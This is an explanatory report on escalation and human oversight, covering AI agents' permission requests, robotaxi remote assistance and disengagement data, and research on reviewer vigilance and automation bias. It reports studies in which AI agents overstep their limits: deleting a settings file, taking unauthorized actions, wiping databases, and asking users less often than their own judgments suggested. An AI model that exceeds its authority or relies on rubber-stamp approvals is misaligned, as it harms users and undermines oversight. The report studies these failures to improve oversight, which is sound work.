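Pochampally first showed ten models a series of proposed actions and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. The models then carried out 48 of the tasks themselves, and every model asked the user less often than it had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user anything in only 4.2% of the tasks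 it carried out.

The two tests differed in several ways (the second didn't mention permission, for example), so the study doesn't show what caused the drop. Still, a developer who relies on a model's judgments about when to ask could easily overestimate how often it will ask in use.

Tests of programming agents have found similar behavior. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given vague instructions for managing live computer systems mainly guessed what to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four agents given the same request to tidy up destroyed a file called .env.old, a name usually given to an old copy of a program's settings and passwords. *SNARE* (2026) found that agents took unauthorized actions about 20% of the time across a wider set of harmless requests. The researchers looked for requests likely to bring out this behavior,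 so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

*SNARE* cites reports from 2025 and 2026 of agents deleting records or wiping databases in live systems. Pochampally describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, that draws on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. The four models tested exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and agents that asked the user first did so less often.

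Clear rules make agents much better at deciding when to ask. When a written policy settled whether to act or ask, the three models Pochampally tested were 97% to 100% accurate, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. But *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that users rarely list the actions that are off limits.

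## What do self-driving records show?

Tests of AI agents mostly use invented tasks and simulated people, but driverless cars on public roads send requests for help to real people every day. Regulators require the cars' makers to report some of what goes wrong. From 2014 until the rules changed in 2026, California also collected reports of disengagements, when automated driving in a test vehicle ended because the system failed or the safety driver took over.

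### What California counted

The state defined a disengagement as an event in which the system detected a failure and left autonomous mode, or in which safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Switching off automated driving for safety reasons in a test vehicle with nobody at the wheel also counted. Taking the wheel just to park at the end of a shift did not count.

Companies with testing permits filed these reports once a year with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the companies' vehicles covered more than 9 million miles on public roads between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025. That total excludes miles on private roads, in other states and in simulations.

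The disengagement record also excludes commercial service. California's 2018 rules tied the reports to testing permits. To get a deployment permit, which allows paid rides, a company had to certify that its vehicles could follow all the rules of the road. Once it had the permit, it didn't have to report disengagements in its deployed service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers. Waymo's latest disengagement report covers only 3.3 million miles.

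The table shows three robotaxi developers' figures for the year to November 2025, which Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* compiled from DMV data.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

A year earlier, Nuro had averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement, so its disengagement rate more than tripled. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that campaigns against the industry's legal proposals, takes this as evidence that Nuro's cars are not ready for passengers. That may be right, but the rate would also rise if Nuro had moved its testing to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner.

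Comparing companies is even less reliable. Zoox and Waymo may test on different roads, at different hours and with different instructions to their drivers, which could help explain why Zoox appears to do three times as well. Chance also matters, because with only 20 disengagements, Zoox's underlying average could plausibly be anywhere from 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. The DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

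### Why fewer disengagements can mean more harm

A disengagement is usually an error that somebody caught, or a false alarm. A silent failure isn't counted, because neither the system nor the driver acted on it. Suppose two companies' cars each make 100 dangerous errors. The first company's safety drivers catch 95 of them, and the second company's drivers, who watch the road less closely, catch 50. The second company reports about half as many disengagements, but its drivers miss ten times as many errors.

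A disengagement can also cause a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that a tiny rounding discrepancy had caused the software to falsely detect a mismatch in the car's location data. The system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A company could count this as the system detecting a failure, but when a system gives up control of a moving vehicle, a person or another system must be able to take over safely.

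California no longer requires these reports. The DMV described the rules replacing them as proposals in February 2026 but adopted them on April 28, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately and others later. The rules also allow driverless heavy trucks, and the Teamsters union sued in August to have the rules repealed. Days later, the DMV issued the first truck-testing permits, according to Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026). The rules are in use, though a court could still overturn them.

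Companies must now report crashes, total miles, certain system failures and immobilizations for both test and deployed vehicles. They must also report hard braking during tests on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. A car that stops abruptly for no good reason can get hit from behind, and rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

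The immobilization reports come closest to measuring the harm done by waiting. They will include how many minutes a vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. But a stop counts only if the vehicle is in an active traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. If a remote worker's advice gets the car moving again, the company doesn't have to report the stop. The state will therefore learn about many of the cases in which advice was not enough, but not how often advice is requested.

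A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, requires robotaxi companies to report every stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo treats its quarterly figures as confidential.

### How many miles it takes to measure rare harm

Crashes measure harm more directly than disengagements do, but the worst ones are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any given mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. The number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

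n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without killing anyone, so a fleet that does so is probably safer than human drivers.

That is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if there has been one death, and 578 million if there have been two. Estimating a death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die.

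For these calculations, Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph, which would have needed 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles and about 400 years to reach 8.8 billion. Waymo reported driving four million miles a week in February 2026. At that rate, it would take 16 months to reach 275 million miles and 42 years to reach 8.8 billion. Nuro would need more than 1,700 years to reach 275 million miles at the rate it tested in California in 2025.

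By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, which is about the distance at which a record without deaths would start to be evidence of safety. Across all companies, federal crash reports since 2021 include two deaths. The calculation of that distance also assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions, but Waymo keeps changing its software and entering new cities. Miles driven by an older version in Phoenix are weaker evidence about how a newer one will drive in Atlanta.

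Harm on a larger scale takes even longer to measure. To show that some type of accident happens less than once in a billion miles, a company would need three billion miles without one, or 14 years at Waymo's February pace. The frequency of some rare events doesn't depend on miles driven. A citywide power outage tests every car in the city at once, and doubling the fleet doesn't produce more outages to learn from.

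### How remote assistance works

Companies design remote assistance differently, but most requests follow roughly the same steps:

1. The car encounters something it can't resolve with enough confidence, such as an unusual road closure.
2. It sends a request to the company's staff, and stops if it needs the answer before continuing.
3. The request waits until a worker is free.
4. The worker looks at the information from the car and answers a question, suggests a route or approves a maneuver.
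5. The car's software checks the advice and follows, changes or rejects it.
6. If nobody answers or the advice doesn't help, the car pulls over or stays where it is until someone comes to move it.

Remote workers may only have to answer yes or no. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, workers also approve maneuvers the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved driving behavior. Workers generally can't steer or brake. Tesla's staff, however, can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

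Connection delays vary between companies. May Mobility reported typical one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500, while Zoox's worst case was 333. Motional's signals take 300 milliseconds from the car to the worker and 80 back. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a comparable limit for remote advice. A worker telling a stopped car whether a road is closed can tolerate a longer delay than one who is steering.

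The wait for help depends much more on the number of workers than on the connection. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Its cars gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent spent on shift. If a request took 30 seconds to handle and agents never paused, they could answer an average of at most three or four requests per ride. The real number could be far lower, and some of the 70 agents have other duties, such as dealing with emergency services after a collision.

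Senator Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often their remote workers step in, and in what share of requests their advice changed the vehicle's plan. All seven declined to say how often workers step in. Aurora replied that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves and that figures from different companies would not be comparable. The same objection applies to disengagement counts, and a standard definition would address much of it. Without these numbers, outsiders learn about remote assistance mainly from its failures.

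### A car that moved without asking

On October 2, 2023, a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over, according to Fortune (2024).

The car had stopped once and could have stayed there. But its software, according to Cruise, mistook the frontal collision for a side impact, and the car pulled forward with her underneath. Driverless cars normally pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, so a maneuver meant to limit harm injured her further.

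The car had the evidence it needed to stop. Roy (2024) reports the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors and concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had been hit and would not have driven on without checking.

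Cruise had agents in Scottsdale, Arizona, monitoring its fleet 24 hours a day, and one of them might have seen the pedestrian's legs on the camera. But the car misclassified the crash and acted without waiting for a person to check, so neither more agents nor a faster connection would have helped. Silent failures like this are hard to address by improving the human side of escalation.

Regulators had trouble getting a full account afterwards. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permits after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

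### A car that asked and got the wrong answer

The school bus incident in Austin happened at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear, dry weather. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

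While the Waymo waited, three human drivers in the lane next to the Waymo's passed the school bus. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus, and then the agent replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, the car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

The car did almost everything that escalation requires. It stopped, flagged that it might be wrong, sent a precise question and waited. Staying where it was would have been legal, but the agent's answer turned that correct decision into a wrong one. The formula H = N p h (1 − r c) leaves out this kind of error.

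Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or an agent without a US driver's license might be to blame. About half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need only a local license. But this agent was in Novi, Michigan, so moving the work back to the United States would not have prevented the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

Austin's school district has documented 19 violations by Waymo cars near its buses, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools have recorded six more. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to correct software that could let a car pass a stopped school bus after slowing or stopping. It had already finished installing the new software by mid-November.

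Most of the violations happened after that. On November 9, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A car might drive on because its software misjudged the bus or because a human agent gave it a wrong answer. A count of violations doesn't show which, and the difference matters because new driving software may not improve the agents' answers.

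### When too many cars asked at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo adopted these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. During the outage, a backlog of these checks left cars standing at intersections.

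At a hearing on January 9, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled vehicles or a timeline of events, calling them trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) provided both in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo started returning cars to the depot because of power outages at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for human help rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed down. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park or recall cars.

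The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a later city hearing (SFCTA (2026)) says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, but that figure is the number of stops. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., in an area that 829 of its vehicles had entered, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo adds that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, and that it can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed help.

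More than 96% of the 1,593 Waymo stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles, and that the company knew of two that first responders had moved. Waymo would not have to report the vast majority of the stops under California's new definition of an immobilization.

The longest stops could still be dangerous. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The city's emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company's executives himself.

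A simple calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Waymo hasn't published how long a request takes to handle, so suppose it takes 30 seconds. If 70 agents, the number Waymo reported two months later, did nothing else, they could answer 140 requests a minute. Spread over 829 cars, that is one answer per car every 5.9 minutes. If each car drives for two minutes between requests, it spends the other 3.9 minutes waiting. In general, once the agents are fully occupied,

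average wait = cars / answers per minute − driving time between requests

| Driving time between requests | Average wait if a request takes 30 seconds | Average wait if a request takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 30 seconds | 1.8 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

The waits include handling time. In the first cell, the agents can keep up, so each car waits only while its own request is handled. Not all 829 cars were on the road in the area at the same time, which would shorten the waits, but the agents also served the rest of the country, which would lengthen them. Either way, waits at a company that plans for ordinary demand can rise from seconds to several minutes without any change in its cars or staff.

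Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. But the software contributed by making every confirmation depend on the same small group of people. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could evidently handle most of them. Waymo has since given its cars more information about outages so that they request confirmation less often. This will shorten the queue, but any car that wrongly judges an intersection safe will be less likely to request confirmation before entering it.

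Adding agents would not help with every mass stoppage. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that passengers were stuck for up to two hours, and calls San Francisco's blackout probably the closest parallel. But the cars in San Francisco were working and waiting for people to answer, while those in Wuhan were stopped by a fault in the system. Answering a driving question would not have fixed that fault. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide.

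### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall crash record is strong. Waymo estimates that over its 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 58. It also estimates 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, or about 78 instead of 435.

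Three crashes is a small number, so chance could have made the record look somewhat better than it is. But if human drivers would have had 58 such crashes, the reduction is still at least 85%, with 95% confidence. The result has also stayed steady as the miles have grown, and Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction over 220 million miles through March.

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the distance its cars drove, based on human crash rates on surface streets in each area. It compares that estimate with the number of crashes its cars had, which it counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It includes only miles without a human driver, so no safety driver could have prevented a crash. It counts every crash regardless of fault, including those in which someone else ran into a stationary Waymo.

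An earlier Waymo analysis, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles and broke the results down by type of crash. Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The cars are probably avoiding some crashes that are hard to avoid, because pedestrians and people at intersections behave unpredictably.

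*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates object that Waymo's data are incomplete. Waymo also makes the comparison with human drivers itself, and the result depends on the benchmark it chooses. An average human crash rate includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system that beats the average by a wide margin may not beat a careful driver by as much. Combining deaths with serious injuries provides enough cases for an informative comparison, but it doesn't show how the cars compare on deaths alone.

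The comparison's biggest limitation for judging escalation is that it counts only crashes. It therefore leaves out the Waymo that passed the school bus in Austin without hitting anyone, and the ambulance that waited 40 minutes in San Francisco. Such incidents may cause far less harm in total than the crashes that Waymo's cars avoid, but nobody has published the figures needed to find out.

### How much credit escalation deserves

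A low crash rate can come from a car that rarely makes mistakes or from people who catch the mistakes it makes. In the formula H = N p h (1 − r c), a low p and a high r c both lower H. If Waymo's cars would have had 30 serious crashes without remote help, instead of the three they had, then escalation prevented 27 of them, or 90%. The published record would be the same if the cars would have had only three without help and escalation had prevented none.

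Some evidence favors the first explanation. Waymo's remote assistance isn't meant to prevent collisions as they unfold. When it was overloaded in San Francisco, the main consequence was blocked roads, and Waymo reported no trouble at the 7,000 dark traffic signals its cars crossed. This fits Aurora's claim that a vehicle remains safe if nobody answers, but only if safety means avoiding a collision, which wasn't enough for the people waiting for that ambulance.

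Remote workers could still prevent crashes by keeping cars out of dangerous situations. A worker who correctly says that a road is closed may prevent a collision a minute later, but nobody would record it as a crash avoided. Other precautions also help prevent crashes, including choosing where to operate and suspending service when conditions get too bad.

Waymo's silent failures, the errors its system doesn't recognize, have not caused many serious injuries in crashes over 271 million miles, whatever share of its errors they make up. This record is reassuring about ordinary driving in the areas where Waymo operates. It is much weaker evidence about a fault shared by every car, because thousands of cars running similar software can go for years without encountering the conditions that expose the fault, and then all encounter them on the same evening.

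Companies could tell the two explanations apart by replaying past requests in simulation to see what the car would have done if no worker had answered. The share of replays that end in a crash would estimate how often workers prevent one, and comparing the replays with what actually happened would show how often their advice made things worse. Aurora already records every session from the moment a specialist opens its remote assistance software, so it has at least some of the data needed.

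## Do people catch the error once a case reaches them?

The harm that escalation prevents also depends on c, the share of escalated errors that the person corrects. The remote agent in Austin had a precise question about the school bus and still answered it wrong. Psychologists have studied similar failures since the 1940s, and their experiments point to four causes. People lose attention during a long watch, overlook things that rarely appear, tend to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgment, and need time to understand a situation they have just taken over.

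### Watching a system that rarely fails

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial and reported when its pointer occasionally moved two steps instead of one. The longer they watched, the fewer of these double steps they detected. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this decline, which also occurs when people listen for sounds. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

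People also become less vigilant when they supervise an automated car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants watched for road hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulator. As the drive went on, they detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, even though the car drove itself.

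People can miss more signals because they have become worse at recognizing them, or because they want stronger evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve for both signals and non-signals, and is on average two standard deviations higher for signals. Someone who reports everything above the midpoint between the two averages will detect 84% of signals and raise a false alarm on 16% of non-signals. If they then require evidence one standard deviation stronger, they will detect only 50% of signals and raise a false alarm on 2% of non-signals, even though their ability to recognize signals hasn't changed.

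Klein and Feltmate describe a long disagreement over how much each contributes to the decline. The second is a particular concern for approval requests because refusing one interrupts the work, so reviewers have a reason to want strong evidence before they refuse.

Safety drivers in test vehicles do this kind of watching on public roads. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It gave no useful warning, so preventing the crash depended on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and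 doing too little to prevent complacency.

The crash is only partly an example of fading attention, because looking at a phone is worse than losing concentration. But a long, uneventful drive probably encourages both. In a commentary on the crash, the human-factors website Visual Expert cites a nearly universal finding that people supervising automated cars respond more slowly the longer the car has been driving itself.

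Even a driver who responds quickly needs time to regain situation awareness, the knowledge of what is nearby, what it is doing and what it is likely to do next. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable steering after taking over from an automated car. At 40 mph, a car travels roughly 0.4 miles in that time. Drivers did better when they expected the handover.

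Remote workers avoid some of these problems because they don't have to keep watch, and a car that has stopped somewhere safe can wait for them.

### Missing errors because they are rare

People who check every case carefully can still miss problems that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, participants searched for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

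*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports a similar effect in people searching for tools among pictures of other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Another group, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 10% of the rare tools. They had often seen the tool and answered "absent" too quickly. But a chance to correct an answer helps only if the answer hasn't already caused harm, and an agent may run a command as soon as its user approves it.

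Rarity also seems to affect experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But if anything, Evans and colleagues would expect radiologists to try harder when they believe the patients are real.

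The rarest targets are the hardest to find. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. People relied on to handle rare cases may therefore miss unusual errors even if they are good at catching errors in general.

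Good escalation should make errors more common among the cases a person reviews. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 10,000 of them wrong. If it escalates 20,000 cases that include 8,000 of the errors, 40% of the cases a reviewer sees are wrong. If it escalates everything, only 1% are. Escalating more cases therefore raises r, the share of errors that reach a person, but the lower error rate may reduce c, the share of those errors the person catches, even if reviewers have enough time for every case.

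### Following the system's suggestion

A request for help often comes with the system's own answer, as when an agent asks its user to approve a command. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggested rating was right for the first 10 scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

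| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI system's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI system was simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to hospitals.

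*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much weaker effect. Pathology experts judged whether the share of tumor cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) and corrected a mistake in 29, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

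*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets did a target identification task, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. They were better than similar members of the public at judging when to trust the algorithm, possibly because of their training, though the researchers can't prove this. People can also do harm by rejecting correct advice. The paper gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

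The pathology result isn't directly comparable with the mammography one, partly because the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The pathologists and cadets also gave their own answers before they saw any advice, while the radiologists saw the suggested rating as they worked. Committing to an answer first may make people less likely to adopt a machine's mistake.

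The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. Many approval prompts also make refusing more work than approving, since approving takes one click and refusing means working out what to do instead.

### Approving a dangerous command

Programming agents can send their users dozens of routine requests and occasionally a dangerous one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people notice the dangerous one. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and approving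 the command had no harmful effect.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped far more of the same commands. If people caught only 13.6% of the errors escalated to them (c = 0.136), a system that escalated 90% of its errors would still let 88% of them through.

With this many testers, the refusal rate is too low to be due to chance. But Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to support a change in its default settings. The testers were also not risking their own files, so they had less reason to study each command than a developer working on a live system. They knew they were being evaluated, though, which may have made them more careful than usual.

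The routine prompts greatly outnumbered the dangerous one, so the testers probably learned to expect nothing unusual. The same can happen in real work, which makes the study more realistic, but the result is weak evidence about people who receive only a few requests. The drop from 17% to 5% is also between different groups of people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

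Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts the basic finding. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely (Willison, 2026). But he wants more independent confirmation of the company's other safety tests.

People did much better in a smaller independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time. Their approval rates ranged from 21% for posting publicly that the user was traveling to 88% for calling the airport to confirm a flight.

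The result may be better because more than a third of the requests overstepped the task, the prompts described each action in plain language, and participants made only 18 decisions. The measure is also different. Approving an action that nobody requested isn't always a mistake, since many people would be glad to have an assistant call the airport.

In another group in the study, a model automatically approved eight of the required actions, leaving participants with 10 prompts, seven of them for actions that overstepped the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who saw every action. This is some evidence against the idea that people catch more errors when errors are common.

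### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People who approve commands by habit can evidently still object when asked a different kind of question.

Unlike a plan, a command may not show what the agent intends to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports about agents' file actions that the researchers examined, 105 involved problems with user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to judge the command. Some reports involved both problems.

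A clear prompt isn't always enough. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a user might approve copying customer records into a folder and later approve sharing that folder, without realizing that the two steps together make the records public. A plan that lists both steps would at least give the user a chance to notice.

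The 39% figure doesn't mean users detect dangerous plans well, though. They may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, and plans may deserve rejection more often than individual commands do.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are rubber-stamping, because 97% of the requests may have deserved approval. In the invented example below, two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests.

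| | Careful reviewer | Habitual reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests received | 20 | 100 |
| Bad requests refused | 19 | 14 |
| Good requests refused | 11 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Bad requests approved | 1 | 86 |

Both reviewers approve the same share of requests, but the second lets through 86 times as many bad ones. A company can tell the two apart only if it knows which requests were bad. It can find out by checking a sample of approvals afterwards or, as Anthropic did, by planting requests that a careful person would refuse.

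Repeated approval also doesn't show that users have come to trust the system. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described giving up on reviewing information because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read.

### Signing off decisions in bulk

The time reviewers spend on each case can reveal more about how carefully they check it than their approval rate does. In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed denials in batches after a computer system flagged treatments that Cigna didn't cover for the patient's condition. According to internal company records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

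The reporters found those figures in the records. Patients later sued Cigna, alleging that it had broken the law by denying claims without a proper medical review. Cigna disputed the reporting. It said the process speeds up payments and doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after treatment.

Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could hardly have caught an error that required reading it. But the figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong. If the computer system was accurate, most could have been correct without the doctors' help.

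Claims about mass approval in military targeting are harder to establish. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, a system that Israel used to suggest targets in Gaza, had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. If they are right, commanders had decided how much error to tolerate before any target reached an operator, and more time per target would not have changed that limit.

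### When reviewers do better

Planting known errors can improve people's performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only 10% of displays. The students found more real targets when the task also included extra displays, many or all containing a T, and gave feedback after each extra display. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The benefit seems to come mostly from making targets appear more common, since a later experiment suggested feedback alone didn't explain it.

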